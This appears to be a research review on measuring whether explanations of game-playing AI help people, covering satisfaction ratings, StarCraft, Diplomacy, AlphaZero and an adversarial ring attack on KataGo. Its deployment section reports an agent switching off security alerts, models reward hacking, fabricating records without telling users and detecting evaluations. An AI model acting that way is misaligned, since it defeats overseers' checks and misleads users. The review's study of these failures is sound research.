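One way to test a questionnaire is to give some people an explanation that contains no information. If they rate it as highly as a useful one, the questionnaire's scores do not distinguish the two. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, a team at the University of Tulsa used this test with chess puzzles about forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

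The team recruited people online who said they knew the rules of chess. Everyone had up to ten practice puzzles and then five test puzzles without help. After a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the best one. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the recommendation already implied. The third group saw an informative explanation instead, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" for the same puzzle.

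The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the study compares ways of measuring explanations and doesn't show whether a program can generate good ones.

The score for each puzzle was

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

so people scored more for solving it quickly and with few mistakes. Someone who found both correct moves in 30 seconds would score 1/√60, or about 0.129. The researchers left out attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or had more than ten mistakes. This reduced the test data from 371 attempts by 97 people to 208 attempts by 70 people.

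| | No explanation | Empty | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the test data | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| People who answered the survey | 29 | 32 | 35 |

The group with informative explanations scored significantly higher on the test than the group with empty ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly higher than the group with none. Practice scores would have been misleading, because the group with empty explanations had the highest average during practice, significantly above the group with none (p = 0.024), but the lowest average once the help stopped.

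After the test, participants rated nine statements on a seven-point scale. Three were about their satisfaction with the practice, three about their satisfaction with the program, and three about how much its explanations had helped. None of the three ratings differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.504, 0.851 and 0.213), but test scores did differ between participants given the empty explanation and those given the informative one.

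The researchers conclude that people are equally satisfied with any coherent explanation, which goes further than their data. With only 32 and 35 people in these two groups, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers had also expected any explanation to satisfy people more than none, but found no sign of this. People may have been annoyed that the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared. The test result is also uncertain, because the analysis appears to treat the 208 attempts as independent although each person made several, which would make the p-values too low.

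### Ratings from people who know their results

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) repeated the comparison with more people and a task that few of them knew. Their 189 participants chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start drawing a state pension. The task isn't a game, but a calculator gives the best age for each case, so the researchers could measure every error in years. An informative explanation might say that someone with a long lifespan should wait because the monthly payments will be higher. The empty explanation said only that waiting until 70 would produce the most benefits.

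People who had seen informative explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years in the test, compared with 3.05 for empty explanations (p = 0.0025) and 2.87 for none (p = 0.073). Satisfaction with the program was again almost the same for both kinds of explanation. The researchers also ran an equivalence test, which narrowly ruled out a difference in satisfaction of half a point or more on the seven-point scale (p = 0.048). This is better evidence that satisfaction was similar than the chess study's lack of a significant difference.

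Two other ratings were more informative. People who made smaller errors were more likely to agree that the practice had prepared them well (r = −0.39 with error) and that the explanations had helped (r = −0.32). Satisfaction with the program had almost no relation to error (r = −0.07), perhaps because two of its three statements were about enjoying the program or working with it. The wording of a questionnaire therefore matters, and not all self-reports are equally uninformative.

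However, participants saw the correct ages and their own errors after every test question, before they filled in the survey. Those who did well knew it and may have credited the practice and explanations. To find out whether people can sense their own understanding, researchers need to collect ratings before revealing any results. Even taking a test without seeing the answers may change how well people believe they understand. Shymanski and colleagues mention that Chromik's participants rated their understanding lower after a test than before it.

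### Confidence in Ms. Pac-Man

The experiment by Towers and colleagues, in which people tried to identify a Ms. Pac-Man player's goal, avoided this problem because participants never found out whether they were right. Each person answered four questions with each kind of explanation and rated their confidence in every answer. After each set of four, they rated how easy the explanation made the task and how well it helped them understand the goal. The table shows averages for these last two ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

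| Explanation | Accuracy | Accuracy when confident or very confident | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 56.8% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 36.7% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 27.8% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 23.9% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38% of those were right. When they were unconfident or very unconfident, 29% were right. Almost all of this difference came from the video, which made people both more confident and more accurate. With the other three explanations combined, people were right 29% of the time when confident and 28% when unconfident.

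People's ratings of ease did not match their accuracy. They found the forecast the hardest to use, although it led to the second-highest accuracy. They rated the description of the next action almost as easy as the video, although they did little better with it than by guessing. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis (Towers, 2025), quotes a participant who found these descriptions easier "as I knew the intentions". The descriptions named only an action, such as moving left, so this person must have supplied the intention themselves.

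Towers and colleagues also report no correlation between accuracy and the ease or understanding ratings within each kind of explanation. That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four questions measure a person's ability only very roughly. Someone who can identify the goal half the time will often get one or three of the four right. The same problem affects the weak correlation between each person's average confidence and their accuracy over all 16 questions (r = 0.159). If everyone had the same 35% chance of being right, their scores would still vary with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and no confidence rating could predict that variation. The comparison between kinds of explanation is more reliable because it uses 400 answers for each.

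### When ratings carry some information

With the video, accuracy rose from 38% for unconfident answers to 49% for neutral ones and 57% for confident ones. So people had some sense of when they were right, but only with the explanation that worked best. Baer and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment with jagged lines. When the coloured band was placed correctly, ratings such as "I understand how the AI works" correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). When the band was partly misplaced, most correlations fell to around zero.

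The ratings also didn't reflect how badly people were doing. In the group whose bands covered only 70% of the right stretch, nobody predicted more than 75% of the classes correctly and the average was close to guessing. Yet 40% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of people given perfect bands. The five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), so asking several questions about satisfaction made the answers look consistent without making them a better guide to accuracy. People using a real system usually can't check whether its explanations are correct, which is when their sense of understanding may be least reliable.

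People can also learn from an explanation they don't like. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) describes an experiment with three Ms. Pac-Man players, each trained to care mainly about one kind of object, such as power pills. Participants saw five positions from each player's games and picked the objects that mattered most to it. Those who also saw altered screens, in which the player would act differently, identified an average of 1.65 of the three players' priorities, compared with 0.8 for those who saw only the positions (p = 0.001). But they were no more satisfied. A one-sided test for higher satisfaction gave p = 0.996, and a value so close to 1 suggests that satisfaction was lower.

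If the researchers had used only ratings, they would probably have rejected these explanations. The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because they excluded 7 of the 30 people in this group and nobody from the group without explanations. Removing the least attentive people from only one group makes its average look better. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered screens, which could apply only to people who had them.

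### Tasks in place of ratings

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them. They call an explanation's ability to change human behaviour its actionability. In their view, ratings measure what people think of an explanation, not whether it serves its purpose. Ratings may also depend heavily on how a question is worded and who answers it, which makes studies harder to repeat. Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning included a user study.

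Gyevnar and Towers propose tasks for two purposes. The first four in the table are for debugging, where someone inspects a player, and the last two are for teamwork, where a person and a player act together.

| Task | What researchers measure | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Whether people predict the next move or moves | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term plans |
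| Goal | Whether people pick the player's goal from a list | Needs a separately trained player for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Whether people predict what the player will try to achieve next | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Whether people know what change would make the player act differently | The smallest such change takes a lot of computing to find |
| Task completion | The team's score | The team may succeed without the explanation |
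| Conflict | How often team members get in each other's way | Hard to measure |

They illustrate the tasks with a small grid world in which a learned soldier protects a farmer from skeletons. The soldier's next action is to move north, its sub-goal is to cross the nearest bridge, and its goal is to keep the farmer safe. A counterfactual question might be what would happen if the farmer stood three squares closer. The soldier would then have time to attack the nearest skeleton. A person could answer one of these questions correctly and get the others wrong, so the choice of task should depend on what the explanation is for.

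The choice also limits which explanations researchers can test. If people have to predict the next move, the explanation can't reveal it, even though a real user might find that helpful. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest recording how long people take, though they admit this measure is very noisy. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, the times for right and wrong answers differed significantly for only one of the four explanations, the description of the next action (p = 0.029).

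An objective score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, people may predict a strong player's moves just because they know the game. The score also has to come from people. The language models that judged explanations for Ai and colleagues gave high marks to texts that didn't help anyone. In the main comparison in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), human players gained more from strategy descriptions written by people, while OpenAI's model o3 gained more from those written by a model.

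### Why satisfaction and trust still matter

The main reply to the case against ratings is that a system can't help people who refuse to use it, however good its explanations are. There is evidence that people's opinions of AI affect whether they want to use it. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted people's intention to use AI, and that perceived usefulness affected this intention through trust and attitudes. *Predictors of Health Care Practitioners' Intention to Use AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2024) found that, among health workers, trust had the strongest link with the intention to use these systems (r = 0.73).

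Gyevnar and Towers accept the point and recommend collecting ratings alongside objective measures, partly to learn whether people will adopt a system and partly to see whether their beliefs match their performance. However, a stated intention to use a system is also a self-report, and it doesn't show that people will use the system well.

People's trust in a system may also rise when they only feel that they understand it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased perceived understanding and perceived trust, and the change in perceived understanding accounted for almost all of the change in trust. Shymanski and colleagues cite a small study by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations of a food recommender raised trust as much as real ones.

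Recent game studies often pair a test of understanding with a rating of trust. Zhang and colleagues report both the experts' predictions in the war game and average trust ratings above 4 for their causal graphs. Qian and colleagues had people watch clips of an original Atari player and its simpler imitation, then rate their trust in each from 1 to 5. Researchers also need to know how well a player plays before they can say whether people's trust in it is justified.

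*GANterfactual-RL* describes a more direct test. Participants compared the Ms. Pac-Man players in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, first to score more points and then to survive longer. The right answers came from 50 games by each player. People who had seen the altered screens knew more about what each player pursued, but knowing that a player goes after power pills doesn't show how long it will survive, and they chose no better than people who had not seen the screens.

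## Do the findings hold in larger games?

Larger games still have fixed rules and a clear result, but they differ from noughts and crosses in having far more positions, hidden information, continuous action or more than two players. They are therefore a natural first test of whether the findings from small games apply elsewhere. But nobody can look up the best move in them, so researchers have to treat a strong program's evaluation as the correct answer or measure something other than good play.

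### Causes and effects in StarCraft II

StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build bases and fight, is a larger game that adds hidden information and continuous action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) used it to test whether people predict a learned player better when its explanations describe causes and effects.

The researchers drew a graph of which quantities in the game affect which others, and labelled each arrow with the action that produces the effect. For example, more supply depots allow more troops, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. A program estimated the size of each effect from the player's training games. To explain an action, the program gives only the first and last links of the chain. It can also explain why the player did not do something else. In one example, the player built a supply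 depot instead of a barracks because it had one depot and the best number, according to the graph, was three.

The 120 participants, recruited online, formed four equal groups. The first saw no explanations, and the second saw which quantity each action was likely to increase. The third saw the causal explanations, and the fourth saw a more detailed version that split the actions into smaller steps. Everyone watched five short clips, then predicted the player's next action in eight new ones. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, for a maximum of 16.

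The causal group averaged 10.90 points, the detailed causal group 10.20, the group that saw single quantities 8.97 and the group with no explanations 8.53. The causal group scored significantly higher than the group with no explanations (p = 0.006) and the group that saw single quantities (p = 0.034). The detailed causal group did not score significantly higher than either. Hardly anyone answered "I don't know", so these scores correspond to about five and a half correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and just over four without.

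People given the causal explanations correctly predicted the player's actions about 68% of the time, but the player was much more predictable than that. In a separate test, a simple program using the same graph predicted its actions 94.7% of the time.

Four ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People rated the causal explanations higher than the single quantities for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail, but not significantly higher for understanding (p = 0.316). As in the smaller games, people's ratings of their understanding did not match their performance.

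Madumal and colleagues cut StarCraft down to four actions and nine quantities, so the player had fewer choices than someone making the first move in noughts and crosses. Participants watched recorded clips and could ask several questions about each, so they faced little of the game's time pressure. The graph also describes the game as much as the player, so part of the improvement may come from participants learning rules of StarCraft, such as that depots allow more troops.

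In a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people wrote 240 explanations of a StarCraft player's behaviour. The explanations mostly referred to a later action that the current one made possible, such as training marines in order to attack. The researchers added these later actions to their own explanations and reported better results than with two other kinds of explanation, in a study of 90 people and three scenarios. This fits the objection that a single move reveals little about a player's aims.

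### Allies and enemies in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They move at the same time and compete for territory, but usually need allies. A single turn has an estimated 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of moves. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2024) uses a version without messages, in which players can signal friendship or hostility only through their moves.

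In a two-player game such as Connect Four, what is good for one side is bad for the other, so one number can describe a move's value to both. In Diplomacy, a move has seven values, one for each power. The program simulates the next turn many times and averages each power's results. It also calculates how each pair of powers' results are correlated. If Austria and Turkey tend to do well in the same simulated turns, their correlation is positive and they are potential allies. Another explanation shows the other players' most likely moves.

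The researchers recruited 26 people who knew the rules and analysed the answers of 23. Each person saw three boards, with a different explanation for each: the likely moves, the values and relationships, or both. For each board, the researchers offered two strategies, one of which had a higher value according to the program. Participants rated how willing they were to choose each strategy before and after the explanation. They also rated how well they understood the effect of their preferred strategy on friends and enemies.

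| Change after the explanation | Likely moves | Values and relationships | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More willing to choose the higher-valued strategy | 57% | 65% | 65% |
| Less willing to choose the lower-valued strategy | 52% | 43% | 57% |
| Higher rating of own understanding | 23% | 36% | 41% |

All these changes were significant except the 23% (p = 0.102). The last row covers 22 people, so its percentages represent five, eight and nine people. A gap of three or four people is too small to show that one explanation was better than another.

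The study shows that the explanations persuaded people, but not that people understood the game or the player better. The same program chose the higher-valued strategy and produced the explanation supporting it. A wrong explanation might have changed people's minds just as often. The researchers could have tested this by including some false explanations to see whether people rejected them.

Orner and colleagues ran a second study with a three-player game in which language models send each other private messages and then accuse or clear one another of a robbery. After seeing the values and relationships, people moved towards the higher-valued message in 73% of cases. This time the researchers left out the likely moves, partly because they could mislead people. The method always used the language model's most likely wording, which sometimes led to an outcome that was unlikely when the model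 wrote with its usual randomness.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess has two players and no hidden information, and it differs from the small games mainly in size. People have studied it for centuries, so researchers can estimate what humans already know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, although the program never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts that the program uses and humans do not, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

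They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces the line of play it prefers and other lines that it rejects. Every position along a line gives the network a set of activations, the numbers computed inside one of its layers. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfies

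v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ is the set of activations after t moves of the preferred line, zₜ⁻ is the same for a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. They chose the weights with the smallest total size, which sets most of them to zero. In an invented example with two numbers, the preferred line gives 3 and 1 and the rejected line gives 1 and 2. Weights of 1 and 0 score the lines 3 and 1, so the first number alone is enough to tell them apart. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality points the other way.

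Each list of weights is a candidate concept, but many candidates are useless or already familiar. To filter them, the researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught to another program. They found further positions that satisfied the same inequality, and picked as the student an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest, where it improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

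The second filter tested novelty. The researchers extracted one set of basic patterns from the network's activations on grandmasters' games and another from its activations on AlphaZero's own games. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the same number of patterns from each set:

novelty = error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero patterns

A concept passed only if this was positive for every number of patterns the researchers tried. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both stages. A concept can pass even if some grandmasters already know it, because a player may know an idea that rarely appears in the sampled games.

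The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them. This approach was very different from giving chess experts a printed decision tree they couldn't understand.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
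|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The paper gives the last gain as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 out of 16. Together, the four players went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues admit it is hard to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

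All four players improved, but this would happen one time in 16 even if the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to get better or worse. The results for individual concepts are also less certain than the paper suggests. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average about seven standard errors above zero. But the changes are whole numbers that add up to 11 puzzles, and with this pattern of rises and falls their standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero.

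Even if the improvement is real, its cause is uncertain without a control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The players may also have learned only that the answers tended to be surprising, and started looking for odd moves. The researchers mention this possibility, but think players at this level are less susceptible to it. They had already used a suitable control with the student programs, training some on random positions. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles.

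The test counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, so it also doesn't separate playing well from knowing how AlphaZero plays. A grandmaster who chose an equally good alternative would have received no credit. The study shows that a few exceptional players chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its examples, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

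Go is larger still, and professionals have trained for years with programs stronger than themselves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. It found that modern professionals leave more of the board unresolved, much as strong programs do. This is consistent with people learning good play from programs. But the change began around 2008, eight years before the program AlphaGo beat a top professional, and the study did not assign players to train with or without a program.

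Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a serious weakness that this long experience with the programs had not revealed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained an attacker to beat one fixed copy of KataGo, a superhuman program that enthusiasts and professionals had used since 2019. The attacker learned only from its own moves in its games against KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

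The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs could beat the attacker. It first lures KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring, and then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. An explanation that displayed these estimates, like the score displays for 9-4-4, would have misled the spectator too.

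People could learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free moves at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players later used the same idea against several other programs. This is good evidence that people can understand a particular program, because they had to know what it would overlook and could not have won by simply playing better Go. But these players were skilled volunteers, and nobody has measured how many ordinary players could learn the attack.

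Wang and colleagues believe that nobody had exploited the flaw before. Ordinary opponents have little reason to build such a ring, and KataGo probably had little practice with one because it learned by playing against itself. A spectator could therefore have watched thousands of normal games, and even predicted the moves well, without learning about the flaw.

The original attack on KataGo won only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger, so a smaller board would also have hidden the weakness. On an 8 by 8 board, KataGo plays so close to perfectly that its developer considers the game tentatively solved. Mistakes are easy to check on small boards, but some may not occur there.

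### Later defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added hand-made ring positions to its training. The researchers trained another version through nine rounds of attack and defence. They also built a program that uses a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. They then trained new attackers against each defence. The table gives the defender's search in visits, the number of times its search examines a position before each move.

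| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

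The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already faced, and some new attacks failed when the defender searched more. The separately trained attacker's win rate against the nine-round version fell from 81% to 4% when the defender had 4,096 visits. But none of the defences stopped every new attack, and most of the successful ones were still forms of the ring. People find the different rings similar and about equally easy to defend against. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two kinds of network, and Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust but still vulnerable.

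The same Go expert also tried to copy the new attacks by hand. One ring attack on the December 2023 version took more than 20 attempts to work at 512 visits per move, while the larger ring worked on the third attempt at 4,096. He managed the gift attack only at one visit per move. The vision transformer was the easiest to beat. So the defences made some attacks harder for a person to carry out, and knowing the general idea was no longer always enough to make them work.

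### Which findings recur

The clearest similarity with the small games is that a gain on one task does not always carry over to another. In StarCraft, causal explanations improved people's predictions but not their trust or their ratings of their own understanding. In Go, professionals became more like the programs in one respect but did not discover how to beat them.

The evidence that explanations can overload people is weaker in larger games. The detailed causal explanations produced slightly lower scores than the simpler ones, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.735). Orner and colleagues forecast only one turn because they judged longer forecasts too hard to follow, but they did not test this. In the Island Game, a correct explanation may have made people play worse, but nobody has repeated that comparison in a game of this size.

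Some studies of larger games also gave participants only small tasks. Participants in the Diplomacy study chose between two strategies, and the grandmasters solved selected puzzles. These studies test whether people can use explanations of isolated decisions, but not whether they can follow a learned player through a whole game, decide which moments matter and notice what is missing. The trial of the After-Action Review in a StarCraft strategy game came closer, but the researchers still chose the two decisions that participants inspected.

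No experiment has tested whether an explanation would have helped Go players find the ring. Wang and colleagues found a trace of it inside KataGo, but they already knew what to look for. A few parts of one layer responded differently when changing a single stone broke the ring. KataGo's old networks are still public, so researchers could give explanations of one of these networks to players who have never heard of the flaw and see whether they find it.

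## What do small games leave out of real deployment?

StarCraft and Go are far larger than noughts and crosses, but their rules still determine who has won, and a spectator who misjudges a player loses nothing. When a system is deployed to do real work, there are usually no rules that determine whether it succeeded, and misjudging it usually has consequences. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a program, or a bank that uses one to screen loan applications, has to act before anyone knows whether the answer is right.

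### Goals and correct answers

The goal of noughts and crosses can be stated completely in one sentence. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations mainly because they cannot state most real goals completely. A medical system designed to lower cholesterol might not account for whether patients will keep to the treatment. A bank may want its system to be fair but be unable to define everything fairness requires.

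Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. The move scores in 9-4-4 were uncertain because each came from only ten random playouts. Anyone can calculate roughly how uncertain those scores were, but not the effect of a requirement they forgot to include.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent applied the instruction to monitoring notifications too and switched off security alerts. The user presumably never thought to make an exception for them.

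Training can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model rewarded for passing a check learns to pass it without doing the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward hacking rate of 0.8%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had rates of 4.1%, and several other companies' models were at 10% or more. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a model given 100 chances would hack at least once 55% of the time, if the chances were independent. A player of 9-4-4 cannot hack its reward like this, because it can earn the reward for a win only by winning.

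Real tasks also lack anything like Böck's table for Connect Four, which gives the result of every position. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that developers may be unable to list all the tests that would show a partly self-driving car is safe. Sometimes the right answer is never known. A bank finds out whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Developers therefore rely on several partial checks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that look for failures. According to Infobae, the audits found models that had fabricated records without telling the user, among other problems. An audit that finds no faults doesn't show that there are none. To measure how many bugs people missed, Khanna and colleagues needed to know the total, which nobody knows for a deployed system.

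### Actions and conditions

Koujalgi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car approaching roadworks, where cones mark the lane instead of painted lines. A researcher could ask people whether the car will hit a cone, but with only two possible answers, nearly everyone may be right or nearly everyone may be wrong. Asking which cone it will hit gives more information, but the car chooses a steering angle and a speed rather than a cone. Both vary continuously, so there is no complete list of actions for people to pick from.

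Gyevnar and Towers suggest offering a selection of actions in such cases. The selection then affects the score, because people can easily rule out absurd alternatives but may be unable to tell very similar ones apart. Partial credit also requires somebody to decide which actions are alike. Koujalgi and colleagues note that in basketball, a researcher could group all jump shots together because they look similar, or group short jump shots with dunks because they earn the same points.

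The problem is worse for language models. A reply of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible forms. Most of these are nonsense, but many very different replies may be equally good, and nobody can rank them all the way the 9-4-4 player ranks its 36 squares.

Conditions can also change after people have formed a mental model, as they do at roadworks. Someone who has only seen the car follow painted lines has little basis for predicting what it will do when it meets cones. In the 9-4-4 study, by contrast, participants watched a player and then made predictions about the same player on the same board. A company may also replace the system. Gray Swan's results vary so much between models that experience with one may be a poor guide to its successor.

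### The people involved

Koujalgi and colleagues paid every participant $20 regardless of how well they predicted, and participants would not have looked bad if the system they assessed played badly. The researchers also could not ensure that participants looked at the explanations, let alone understood them. They expect an analyst in industry to have more reason to be careful.

Professionals also differ from volunteers in what they know and how much time they have, and Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that both affect which explanations people need. Someone making a bedside decision or running an industrial plant has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist studying a large dataset may be willing to spend hours on one. The 9-4-4 participants had five minutes for each of their first three games and nine and a half for the last. An explanation that works at that pace could take too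 long to understand at the bedside or lack the detail a scientist needs.

In a game study, researchers consider only the needs of the people who see the explanation. A loan decision mostly affects the applicant, who may learn only that the bank has refused. An explanation that helps a loan officer work faster may be useless to an applicant who wants to challenge the decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim, writing before new European data rules took effect in 2018, expected the rules to require explanations of automated decisions that "significantly affect" people. They suggest collecting cases of discrimination in lending and testing whether a system's output helps a lawyer assess them. Small games have no similar task, because nobody outside the game depends on the result.

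### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide tests of explanations into three levels:

- **Application-grounded** tests use a real task, or part of one, and the people who would normally do it, such as doctors making diagnoses. The comparison should include explanations written by other people.
- **Human-grounded** tests use laypeople and a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a system's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
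- **Functionally-grounded** tests use no people. A measurable property, such as the size of a decision tree, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Most of the game experiments were human-grounded, including the prediction tasks in 9-4-4, Four Towers and StarCraft. The Connect Four tournament between saliency methods was functionally grounded, as was Gaines's judging of rules by their size. The AlphaZero study with grandmasters comes close to being application-grounded, because learning new ideas from a strong program is part of a chess professional's work. The level therefore depends on what the explanation is for as well as on the size of the game. But a test that is realistic for chess players is still a distant substitute for a test in a hospital.

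Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend tests without people mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated the property being measured. They mention that many researchers consider decision trees interpretable. But the chess experts could not understand ID3's correct tree at all, so that assumption needs checking.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose connecting the levels with a large table that has a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and the measured performance in each cell. Patterns in the table could show what different tasks have in common, and so which features a simplified task needs to keep. Filling the table would take a lot of work, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

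### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

Predicting a system's output is a common proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real decision. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such a task gives the same results as the decision itself.

The online study used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 people judged the food themselves: 18 had no help, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw its recommendation with an explanation.

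Everyone who received explanations saw a different kind in each half of the session. One showed four plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Accuracy means predicting the AI's answer correctly in the proxy task and judging the food correctly in the decision task.

| | Proxy task | Decision task |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar plates (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
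| Trust with ingredient lists (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Preferred similar plates overall | 62% | 37% |
| Accuracy with similar plates when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with ingredient lists when the AI made a mistake | 41% | 48% |

People trusted the similar plates more in the proxy task (p = 0.02) and the ingredient lists more in the decision task (p = 0.01). A designer who relied on the proxy task would have chosen the similar plates because people liked them, and accuracy scores on that task didn't favor either. In the decision task, people preferred the ingredient lists but were much more likely to accept wrong advice when shown the lists (p = 0.01). This difference barely shows in overall accuracy across the 24 plates, which was about 73% with the lists and 74% with the similar plates, because people were slightly more accurate with the lists when the AI was right.

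Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The p-value of 0.02 for the gain from adding explanations is too low, because the analysis treats each person's 24 answers as independent. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation doesn't have this problem. Someone who simply accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, so people and the AI together did no better than the AI alone.

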